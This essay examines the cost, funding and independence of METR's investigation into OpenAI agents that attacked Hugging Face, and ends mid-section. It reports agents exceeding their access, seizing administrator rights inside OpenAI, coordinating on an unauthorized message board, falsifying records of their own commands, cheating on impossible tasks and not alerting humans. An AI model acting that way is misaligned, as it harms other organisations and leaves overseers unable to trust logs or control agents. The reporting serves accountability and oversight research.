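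Regulating auditors could cost more than the computing they use. In 2025, the Government Operations Agency estimated that running the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, while ten investigations the size of METR's would use $4 million in credits. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the July version of SB 813, which included a state commission, to have ongoing costs "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars." The Legislature removed the commission, and the last Assembly analysis lists the bill's cost to the state as "Unknown."

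### What $400,000 is to an auditor

The same $400,000 would be a much larger expense for a nonprofit such as METR. Its tax filing for 2026 isn't due until next year, so its current budget isn't known. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million in funding through The Audacious Project, which collects money from large donors. Spread over three years, that would be a little under $6 million a year, of which $400,000 is about 7%. METR has probably grown since then, so the true share may be lower, but $400,000 would still be a lot to spend on computing for six days' work.

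METR is one of the best-known organizations in its field, and a newer one would have more trouble paying for a $400,000 investigation. A nonprofit with ten employees and an annual budget of $2 million would have to spend a fifth of its budget on it, and choose between the computing and two or three researchers' salaries.

A nonprofit could charge the client for the computing, as both California laws allow. But the client would have to agree at the start to a large and uncertain expense, and a client under investigation has reasons to prefer a smaller one. METR avoided this problem by accepting free credits, but it then relied on OpenAI for its main tool. An audit can therefore be easily affordable for the company being audited and too expensive for the people best placed to carry it out.

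### How many evaluators there are

Even with unlimited credits, there might not be enough people to do the audits. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organizations that promotes independent testing of AI, has twelve members. Many of them grew with donations from the effective altruism movement, which funds work on risks from AI, and some of the same people are involved in several of them. Accounting firms, commercial security testers and government institutes also assess AI systems, so the total supply is larger. California won't have its own count until its auditor register opens, and the register will cover only people who check compliance with state law.

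Demand for evaluators rose quickly in the fall of 2026. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Khari Johnson described the wider trend in an October CalMatters article, which the Lost Coast Outpost republished as *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). After the summer's attacks, the chief executives of leading AI companies had committed to independent evaluations, and nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for them. Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

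That last idea, known as embedding, would take a lot of evaluators' time. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 people had signed by October, asks every frontier AI company to take in several evaluation organizations with different expertise. It cites public statements supporting embedding by the heads of five companies. If each company took in three organizations, there would be fifteen placements, more than the Forum has members. One organization could serve two companies, but the same staff couldn't work at both at once.

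The letter's conditions would also shrink the pool of auditors. Under them, embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they assess, which would probably rule out an accounting firm that already audits the company's finances or sells it consulting. Large accounting firms are also the auditors that could most easily advance $400,000 for computing. Stricter independence rules would therefore leave more of the work to small organizations that need someone else to pay for their tokens.

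Using AI to do the reading lets the available people cover more, but only up to a point. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom TNW quotes, called the tools "unproven and currently flawed" and the human time available "completely inadequate." If demand for experienced evaluators grows faster than their number, their pay will rise, and audits could become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. AI developers compete for the same people and can usually offer them more.

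Three investigators, one of them on loan from another nonprofit, published their report four weeks after METR's agreement with OpenAI. Working at that speed without a break, the same team could investigate about a dozen incidents a year and would have no time left to evaluate new models.

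## The objection that OpenAI paid for and limited the inquiry

Critics argue that even a cheap audit is worth little if the company under examination decides what the auditor can see and publish. They care less about the size of METR's computing bill than about METR's dependence on OpenAI, which supplied the credits, set the dates, held the records and could remove parts of the report.

No law required OpenAI to allow an outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI objected to this arrangement in a September Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. They wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent."

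### What OpenAI and METR agreed

On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate cases in which AI agents act against their developers' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the proposal would have companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to a deeper inquiry into what drove the agents. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day, so readers can compare the proposal with the terms METR accepted.

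Six of the seven agreed questions closely resemble questions in the proposal. They concern which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the remaining question, whether the nature of the ExploitGym test contributed to the agents' behavior. OpenAI had an interest in asking it, because a flaw in the test's design would be a less alarming explanation than the model's own tendencies. But the question was also reasonable, since METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat.

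Three subjects in METR's proposal were missing from the agreement:

- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behavior arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it

These subjects matter most for judging whether something similar will happen again. The limit stopped METR from investigating at least one promising lead, which was an OpenAI researcher's remark that the company had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases. METR reported the remark because this training might explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on a message board.

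The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation from the inquiry. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Because the two reports came out on the same day, readers could easily assume that METR had confirmed OpenAI's account.

The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could request data, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. Having to work on the premises made the report harder to check. They wrote some of it elsewhere, and they acknowledge in several footnotes that they could not confirm certain details after leaving. In one case, they could not tell whether an agent had gone through with an experiment that would probably have ruined its own task.

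METR also could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution and does not seem to have been aimed at METR.

Still, the lack of access to the model limited the investigation a lot. With access, METR could have put new copies of the model in the same situation and changed one condition at a time. For example, it could have given them a solvable task or removed the message board, and seen whether they still tried to break out. Instead, METR had to infer the agents' motives from the transcripts.

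### The dates OpenAI chose

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. It told METR that on June 26 a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store that later housed the message board. The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. METR's transcripts support the end date, and Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access that day. The investigation's scope did not include checking OpenAI's reason for the start date.

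These dates make sense for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out much of what OpenAI's agents did that summer. OpenAI disclosed some of it in a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference. Agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. By July 19, they had administrator permissions on a cluster of computers inside the company.

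The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who spent three days reading METR's and OpenAI's reports, wrote that the break-in at OpenAI "seems like an even more concerning incident" than the one METR investigated. That seems right, because agents that control a company's internal systems may be able to interfere with the tools its staff would use to notice and stop them.

The end date also left a gap in the evidence about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained permissions that probably let them edit or delete messages. METR thinks they probably didn't, because earlier attempts had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But METR had no transcripts from after July 13, so it could not check.

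### OpenAI's control over the text

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version and withheld the rest, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the withheld excerpts.

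OpenAI also removed some figures on transcript length, technical details about how agents' working environments restarted, and context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The last removal is the most troubling, because the public would want to know few things more than how OpenAI trained a model that attacked another company. Readers cannot tell whether the missing passage would have revealed a trade secret or a mistake.

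METR marked that redaction in the text. For unmarked redactions, it relies on a statement on the report's first page that OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the gap, METR was supposed to say so in that statement. This is a clever safeguard for an investigator with little bargaining power, but it depends on METR's judgment of what is important.

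The statement also doesn't cover changes that METR itself made in response to OpenAI's comments on several drafts. These included corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Much of this could have been ordinary editing, and some probably made the report more accurate. But most people will know the 91-page report only from its summary, so emphasis matters, and readers cannot see what METR changed.

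Some critics therefore deny that the report was meaningfully independent, although they praise the people who wrote it. They think OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without giving up control.

### METR's answers

METR's funding policy addresses the charge that OpenAI paid for the inquiry. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest, and in this case it disclosed the credits.

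To show what data it could access, METR can point to a detailed timeline at the end of its report. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, though the entries arrived late on the last day of the visit.

On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for an even broader set of data. METR offered to publish without this data if it could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling everything would take substantially longer.

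During its second visit, METR measured how much was missing from its transcripts. It drew a random sample of 100 messages, identified 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack, and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them most of what they had requested in a revised proposal. METR estimated that the final set of transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

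On its third visit, METR discovered from the new transcripts that agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so that a transcript could show one command when the agent had run another. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsifications, all apparently small tests. METR's earlier search for deception had missed the technique. OpenAI had handed over data that made its agents look worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was staging a harmless investigation. But the public might never have learned about the falsified records, one of the report's most important findings, if OpenAI had not extended a third invitation.

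The published report also reflected badly on OpenAI, so if the company used its redactions mainly to protect its reputation, they were not very effective. METR found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human, although many agents recognized that the attack was out of scope. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, 2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's own report, which left most of the important open questions unanswered, and found METR's far more revealing.

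The harshest criticism is hard to accept because METR reached its own conclusions, published damaging ones and explained the terms it had worked under. But it did not control which questions it could investigate or how much evidence it received. Its report is therefore much better evidence of what happened between July 7 and July 13 than of how dangerous OpenAI's agents were in general.

### The wish to be invited back

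Some of the best evidence for the critics' case comes from a footnote in which METR explains that its work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies. Its investigators knew that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. These concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and the negotiations over redactions. METR still stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

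METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and its concern isn't purely selfish. If a harsh report led every AI company to keep outsiders away, the public would know less about the next incident. In a voluntary system, an investigator who wants more incidents investigated has good reason to be tactful.

But a company that wants gentle treatment can take advantage of this. The investigators already know that it can decline to invite them next time, so it doesn't have to threaten them. METR does not identify the judgment calls it had in mind, so readers can't tell whether it softened an adjective or left out a paragraph.

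METR also deals with OpenAI regularly. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR summarized on June 26. Less than two weeks later, copies of that model were on the message board. An investigator who has already evaluated a model may be reluctant to find that the evaluation missed something important. There is no sign that this influenced the report, and most of the attackers ran on a different model, but it is still a possible conflict of interest, even without any payment.

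California's new rules might not cover an auditor's hope of being invited back. AB 1405 does not clearly include that hope among the ties it restricts, especially when the auditor is a nonprofit that charges nothing.

### What money from elsewhere would have changed

METR could have depended on OpenAI for money, computing, data or permission to publish. Money from another source would have reduced some of these dependencies much more than others.

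METR didn't depend on OpenAI for money in this case, and it could probably have paid for the computing itself. It had considerably more money than its 2024 grant suggests. On August 14, between the second and third visits, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Those commitments may cover several years, but the investigation's $400,000 in credits was about 0.6% of the total.

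The more serious financial concern is that METR routinely relies on free computing from the companies it assesses. In a security update on August 31, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen a key to one of its accounts and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. An AI developer, which METR doesn't name, had donated the credits.

The attacker used 50 percent more computing than the investigation of OpenAI did, and METR did not notice at the time. An organization that had to pay for its own tokens would probably have monitored their use more closely. The theft also suggests how expensive it would be for METR to replace all the free computing it uses for investigations and for everyday research and engineering.

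Paying for the computing would have removed only part of METR's dependence on OpenAI. If METR had bought the same tokens at list price, OpenAI would have earned about $400,000 from an investigation of its own agents. METR would still have needed special access that ordinary customers don't get. GPT-5.6 Sol normally runs with filters that block some material related to hacking, and these interfered with the analysis until OpenAI let METR turn them off, which METR calls "crucial for our work." OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use the model.

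Buying tokens from a competitor such as Anthropic would have made METR less dependent on OpenAI's technology and partly addressed the concern about a model reading transcripts written by its own copies. But OpenAI would have had to let transcripts full of its trade secrets be processed on a competitor's servers, and it might understandably have refused.

METR could have avoided that problem by downloading a model and running it on machines inside OpenAI's offices, but it would have needed the machines and OpenAI's permission to install them. It's unclear from METR's report whether METR asked to use another company's model. With enough money, METR could have had more choices, but OpenAI would still have had to agree to them.

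More money would have made almost no difference to METR's access to data. When OpenAI decided on August 3 not to assemble the broader set, it gave lack of time as the reason. METR's most useful leverage was that it could tell readers most of the relevant activity was missing. This was free, but it only works on a company that cares what readers will think. A larger budget might have paid for more investigators, but OpenAI decided how many days they could spend in its offices and which records they received.

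Donor funding would not have changed the terms for publication either, because METR accepted OpenAI's right to redact in exchange for seeing confidential material. METR already had no fee to lose by refusing those terms, although a wealthier organization can more easily refuse bad terms. If METR had refused, there would likely have been no independent report.

The complaint that OpenAI paid for the inquiry is considerably weaker than the complaint that it limited the inquiry. If a foundation had provided the $400,000, METR could have avoided accepting a gift from OpenAI and the report would have looked more independent, but it would still have had the same seven questions, dates and redactions.

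The free credits may even have made the investigation more thorough, because METR didn't have to ration its use of the model. An evaluator that couldn't afford to buy the credits itself would be at greater risk, since the company could limit its investigation by limiting the credits.

### How the terms have changed

The terms of the August investigation were better than some that METR had accepted before. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of how OpenAI had tested whether someone could modify one of its freely downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b, for dangerous uses. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to share its post with OpenAI "for review and approval." OpenAI also gave METR guidelines on which recommendations were in scope.

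OpenAI had narrower formal power in the Hugging Face investigation. It could remove non-public information, but METR does not describe any right for OpenAI to approve the report as a whole. Outsiders can criticize the terms in such detail mainly because METR had secured the right to describe them.

OpenAI later gave outsiders access to part of what the August agreement had excluded. On October 22, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. The test did not investigate the July attack, but it lasted several times as long as the six days in August. In March, Anthropic had allowed a similar three-week test of its own monitoring.

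METR's policy on money appears not to have changed as of late November, but it has long wanted firmer rights of access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR acknowledged that AI companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access. METR thought it important for outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and access commitments, but added, "We do not yet have such arrangements."

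METR has since gained much deeper access to OpenAI, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the August agreement covered a single incident, and METR's account of it includes no right to return after another incident.

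## What the $400,000 bought and what it left out

METR published the $400,000 total without a breakdown. But its report describes the analysis in detail and OpenAI's prices are public, so readers can reconstruct a rough breakdown. The main missing figure is the exact length of the transcripts, which OpenAI redacted, so any reconstruction has to assume a length.

### What the model had to read

The message board was a smaller job despite its 1.2 million entries, because the entries were short. If each was 200 tokens long, the whole board came to 240 million tokens, and running it through GPT-5.6 Sol once would have cost $1,200. METR sorted most of the entries with search patterns instead of a model, which ordinary software can do almost for free.

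Analyzing the roughly 1,300 transcripts was the expensive part. METR ran twelve sweeps over the full set, each using GPT-5.6 Sol to search for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face, tampering with transcripts or trying to alert a human. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so Sol went through the transcripts one window at a time. For each window, it listed the relevant entries, explained them, rated their importance from 1 to 5 and justified the ratings.

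METR also had Sol pick out the five most important messages an agent had written in each window and the ten most important it had read, which was in effect a thirteenth pass over everything. METR had already run eight of the sweeps once, on the second visit, when it had only about 285 transcripts.

Some other jobs probably cost much less than their descriptions suggest. METR repeated its test with 100 random messages on the final set of transcripts, and this time an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of them. The agent must have relied mainly on text search, because rereading all the transcripts for every message could have cost millions of dollars.

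The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. An analysis agent wrote a script to find the moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. METR then estimated the times in between, with a median error of 12 seconds across about 139,000 test cases. Writing and checking the script took some work, but running it on more transcripts would have cost almost nothing.

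The cost of the follow-up to each sweep is harder to estimate. Analysis agents read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, went back to the transcripts for context, sometimes sent another agent to read a whole transcript, and wrote up their conclusions. METR also ran many analyses that its report doesn't describe. These could account for a tenth of the bill or half of it.

### Token prices in August

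OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol on August 21, five days after METR's last visit. VeitB (2026) announced the cut on OpenAI's developer forum in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, and another user replied with a table of old and new prices. The old prices, which applied to METR's work, were $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Input is the text the model reads, and output is the text it writes, including its reasoning.

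OpenAI also had a much lower price, $0.50 per million tokens, for cached input, which is text that the model has recently processed and that OpenAI has kept in temporary storage. This discount matters a lot for agents, because an agent's model processes the earlier text again at every step. An agent that takes 100 steps and processes 200,000 tokens at each one uses 20 million tokens of input, which costs $100 at the full price and $10 at the cached price.

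*GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's documentation page for the model, lists double the usual input price and 1.5 times the usual output price for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Storing text in the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input. The page dates from after the price cut, but the same surcharges probably applied earlier in August.

Output tokens were probably a small part of METR's bill, even though each cost six times as much as an input token. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but even 2,000 pages of 500 words would be about 1.3 million tokens, or $40. The agents' reasoning would have added to that. If Sol wrote 2,000 tokens, including reasoning, for every 250,000 it read, output would have added about 5% to the cost of a sweep.

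### A worked example

The calculation below is illustrative because METR has not published its own. Suppose the average transcript was 5 million tokens long, which fits METR's description of "often many millions."

1. 1,300 transcripts of 5 million tokens make 6.5 billion tokens.
2. At $5 per million, one pass over them costs $32,500.
3. Twelve passes cost $390,000.

That figure is already close to METR's total, and it omits several costs. The thirteenth pass would add $32,500, and the eight earlier sweeps over 285 transcripts would add $57,000, bringing the sum to about $480,000 before any of the follow-up. So either the average transcript was shorter than 5 million tokens, or METR paid the cached price for much of its input.

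The table shows how much the result for twelve sweeps depends on these assumptions. It counts input only.

| Average transcript | One pass at $5 | Twelve passes at $5 | Twelve passes, all with long inputs | Twelve passes, best case for caching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million tokens | $6,500 | $78,000 | $156,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 million tokens | $13,000 | $156,000 | $312,000 | $31,000 |
| 5 million tokens | $32,500 | $390,000 | $780,000 | $76,000 |
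| 10 million tokens | $65,000 | $780,000 | $1,560,000 | $153,000 |

Caching would save the most if Sol read each window once and answered all twelve questions about it while the text was still in OpenAI's cache. METR would have had to plan for this, but it added four of its sweeps only on the last visit. Its report doesn't mention caching.

Several rows could match the actual bill. Transcripts of 2 million tokens would match if most requests were long, and transcripts of 10 million would if caching worked well and the follow-up was expensive. Either way, the analysis agents must have read tens of billions of tokens, and possibly hundreds of billions.

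The total works out to about $300 per transcript, including every sweep and all the follow-up. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong described reading all the transcripts as "nigh prohibitive." It is for people, since someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours for a single transcript of 5 million tokens, and more than 160 years of full-time work for the whole set. A model can read the whole set once for about the price of a new car.

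METR could also have spent less. Three of the twelve sweeps looked for large joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks, but METR had no time to read and use much of the analysis they produced. In the worked example, three sweeps cost $97,500, about a quarter of the bill.

With so little time, it made sense to run sweeps that might be useful. But an auditor that paid for its own tokens would probably have run fewer sweeps, or tried each one on a sample first. METR gave "no natural token spend ceiling" as one reason it had missed the theft of its donated credits. The $400,000 is therefore what investigators used when tokens were free to them, which is somewhat more than they would have needed.

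### How fast the credits could go

OpenAI limits how many tokens a customer can use per minute. METR's limit was 40 million on the first visit, the same as the highest public tier's. OpenAI raised it to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third.

At 400 million tokens a minute, uncached input costs $2,000 a minute, so $400,000 would last 200 minutes. METR obviously didn't run at full speed for long, because people had to write instructions, wait for results and decide what to ask next.

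The higher limit still made a big difference. In the worked example, twelve sweeps use 78 billion tokens, which would take three and a quarter hours at 400 million tokens a minute but 32 and a half hours without a break at the public limit. The third visit lasted only two days, so METR would have had to drop most of the sweeps or ask for another visit. An auditor with $400,000 of its own money and an ordinary account therefore could not have done the same work in the same time.

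The speed also makes budgeting difficult. A badly written instruction could use up tens of thousands of dollars before anyone looked at the first results. After the theft of its credits, METR added spending alerts to its accounts where it could.

If sweeps made up most of the bill, most of the money went on the last two days. The third visit accounts for almost 90% of the reading in the worked example, because METR had more than four times as many transcripts and ran more sweeps on them. On the first visit, each sweep covered only 10 to 30 transcripts and would have cost at most $750. An investigation that ended after the planned two days might have cost far less, but mainly because OpenAI had not yet handed over most of the evidence.

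### Costs outside the figure

The $400,000 leaves out the investigators' own time, which went well beyond their six days at OpenAI. METR sent OpenAI substantially revised drafts on August 2, 7, 13, 19 and 21. METR doesn't report anyone's hours, but if all three investigators worked full-time for the four weeks from the agreement to publication, they worked about 480 hours. That time would have cost $72,000 at $150 an hour for salary and overhead, or $240,000 at a consulting firm that charged $500 an hour.

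OpenAI's staff did a lot of work too. Besides the nine interviews, a researcher helped METR examine the 18.8 million other entries in the same part of the software store, to check that they weren't messages. OpenAI also assembled three sets of transcripts, repeated METR's completeness test starting from 2,000 messages, looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and commented on four drafts. It would have needed some of this work for its own inquiry. In an ordinary audit, the client bears these costs internally, and they never appear on the auditor's invoice.

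Limits on time and computing can also determine what work gets done. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions within its limits, so METR's agents had to estimate times that OpenAI's engineers would otherwise have reconstructed.

An auditor also has to pay for security, even when it has no clients. METR puts information about a company's internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data. This year it hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer, and increased its use of an outside security firm, but it doesn't give the cost. Two specialists could easily cost $500,000 a year, which would add $50,000 to the price of each investigation for an organization that did ten a year. In this case, OpenAI provided some of the security because the investigators worked in its offices.

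If these guesses are right, the cost on the investigators' side was between $500,000 and $700,000, and well over half of that was computing. Computing's share is unusually high for professional work because there was an enormous amount of text.

The figure also excludes OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's technical report covers an outage that agents caused in early July and the agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, neither of which METR investigated. Experiments on the unreleased model would have added the cost of running new agents, perhaps for days at a time.

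### What the credits cost OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't publish what it spends on chips, electricity and staff to run its models, so the gift's cost to OpenAI is unknown. Some of the work also has no clear list price, because OpenAI gave METR a "rail-free" version of Sol for part of the analysis that isn't on the public price list.

The price cut of August 21 shows how loosely list price and cost are connected, since it changed nothing about the work METR had finished five days earlier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sells the model. Its notice *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the new prices as $4 for input and $20 for output, at least through November 21. At those prices, the twelve sweeps in the worked example cost $312,000 instead of $390,000.

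Prices can also lag behind costs. VeitB quotes a late-July announcement in which OpenAI said it had cut its serving costs by 20% after having GPT-5.6 work on its own efficiency. OpenAI then lowered the prices of two smaller models, Terra and Luna, but kept Sol's price the same for another three weeks. If the savings also applied to Sol, METR's tokens were getting cheaper for OpenAI to provide while their dollar value stayed the same.

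The cost to OpenAI also depends on what its machines would otherwise have been doing. If they would have been idle, the cost was mostly electricity. If METR's work displaced paying customers, OpenAI lost up to $400,000 in revenue. If serving the tokens cost half the list price, the gift cost OpenAI $200,000, but METR would still have needed $400,000 to buy the same tokens. An auditor that has to buy its own tokens should therefore budget at the list price.

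### Cheaper tokens

The price of the same reading has already fallen by more than half. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scores better on benchmarks than GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI confirmed the prices are permanent. At these prices, METR's $400,000 would have come to $160,000 if it had all been for input and about $133,000 if it had all been for output. Most of it was probably for input, so the real figure would be near $160,000.

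Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has measured how costs fall over a longer period. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), gives the same rate as a 47% fall per quarter since 2023. At that rate, a $400,000 analysis would cost about $31,000 after one year and $2,400 after two.

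The rate of decline varies widely around that average. The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches that level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition drives the price down. METR's analysis would cost between $5,000 and $85,000 after a year, depending on which rate applies. GPT-5.6 Sol was a recent model in August, which is a reason to expect the cost to fall quickly at first.

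But benchmark questions are a poor match for METR's work. One of Roodman and Bye's examples is a multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on it for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later the much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Much of the saving came from a small model catching up with a big one. Nobody has shown that small models catch up as quickly at following an agent's plans through millions of tokens of abbreviations and half-finished code.

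Other measurements also suggest that costs fall more slowly for harder tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of math problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024. At the slower rate, METR's $400,000 bill would fall to about $124,000 after a year.

A reader named Mira objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that using AI for real work also requires retries, checks and a person to sign off on the result. Mira expects those costs to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, which seems right for investigations. If the cost of computing fell to $31,000 and the investigators still cost between $72,000 and $240,000, the total would fall only two- to fivefold, and people would become the larger expense.

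List prices can also go up. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors currently cover AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be due to this subsidy. Two of the Google Gemini models in Franzen's price comparison are due to double in price on January 1, 2027.

### More agents and stronger readers

A falling price per token lowers the bill only if the amount of reading grows more slowly than the price falls. The amount of reading will probably grow, because companies are running more agents and giving them longer tasks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, if they run on cheap models. Most of those agents will never be part of an incident, but an incident with four times as many agents, whose transcripts were a little over three times as long, would cancel out a 13-fold fall in price.

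METR's costs could easily have been higher. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, and METR read the transcripts of only those that had used the message board, which a simple text search could identify. If there were 30,000 agents in all, with transcripts of the same length, one pass over all of them would have cost $750,000. That estimate may be too high, because agents that never found the board probably had less to write about. But if the agents had communicated without leaving such an obvious trace, the investigators might have had to search far more of the records.

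Auditors may also need the best model available, and the best models have not been getting cheaper per token. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 at $5. GPT-5.6 Sol also started at $5, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September for the hardest work, costs $10 for input and $50 for output. The input price of OpenAI's leading model quadrupled over those releases, while the price of matching an older model fell sharply.

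The case for using the strongest model is that an auditor has to understand agents that may be trying to hide something. GPT-5.6 Sol missed some of the tampering in METR's transcripts because the methods were complicated. As the agents under investigation improve, a model that was good enough to analyze them in August may not be good enough a year later. A stronger model might also need fewer retries, which would offset part of its price.

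Specialized models can cost even more. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6-cyber, a separate model for work on hacking, at $12.50 for input and $75 for output. Running the twelve sweeps on it would cost $975,000 in the worked example.

### Which part of the bill matters most

A simple formula covers most of the cost of having a model read transcripts:

**cost = records × length × passes × price**

Records are the transcripts the auditor reads, length is the average number of tokens in each, passes is the number of times a model reads the whole set, and price is the cost per input token. The formula excludes output and follow-up. The table below assumes 5 million tokens per transcript and twelve passes without caching.

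| Case | Transcripts | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in August | 1 | $5 | $300 |
| METR's set, GPT-5.6 Sol in August | 1,300 | $5 | $390,000 |
| METR's set, GPT-6 Luna | 1,300 | $0.10 | $7,800 |
| METR's set, GPT-6 Sol | 1,300 | $2 | $156,000 |
| METR's set, GPT-6 Astra | 1,300 | $10 | $780,000 |
| All agents on a large test, GPT-6 Sol | 30,000 | $2 | $3,600,000 |

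Doubling any of the four terms doubles the cost, so the term that varies most matters most. Between incidents, that is the number of records, which can be one or tens of thousands. The auditor can't control it, and it doesn't depend on prices. If the next incident involves a single agent, the reading might cost very little, although TNW follows the $400,000 figure with the remark "That was one incident," as if the next one would cost about the same.

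Once the records are fixed, the choice of model affects the cost most. GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna, a much bigger difference than a year of falling prices would make at Epoch AI's average rate. OpenAI encourages customers to use its cheaper models for bulk reading. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* suggested that the July price cuts could make large-scale document analysis economical.

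METR did a little of this, using GPT-5.6 Terra to sort about 110,000 messages by topic. Terra's price was then $2 per million input tokens, so if each message took 3,000 tokens of input, the input cost about $660.

An auditor could also combine models. Luna could read all 6.5 billion tokens for $650 and flag the most suspicious 5%, which Astra could then reread for $3,250. The total would be $3,900, compared with $65,000 for Astra alone. This method works only if Luna flags the right 5%, and it might miss agents that had disguised their actions well. The auditor would have to run Astra on a random sample of the unflagged text to estimate how much Luna missed.

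The easiest way to cut the cost is to make fewer passes. Asking Sol all twelve questions in one pass would have cost $32,500 in the worked example, though a model looking for twelve things at once may search for each less carefully. Auditors can also save money by waiting longer for answers. The price list for the GPT-6 models includes rates at exactly half the standard ones, which matches the discount OpenAI has long given for work it can return within a day. METR had six days on the premises and could rarely have waited overnight for an answer, but an auditor with a month of access could have. The short visits OpenAI offered may therefore have made the investigation more expensive as well as less thorough.

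## How far AI analysis can replace human investigators

GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts for a tiny fraction of what human readers would have cost, but that saving is useful only if its findings were right. METR acknowledges that they often weren't, though it also reports several checks with good results. Both can be true because the checks mostly measured how well the analysis agents could find things, while many of the errors were in interpreting what they found.

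### How the findings reached the investigators
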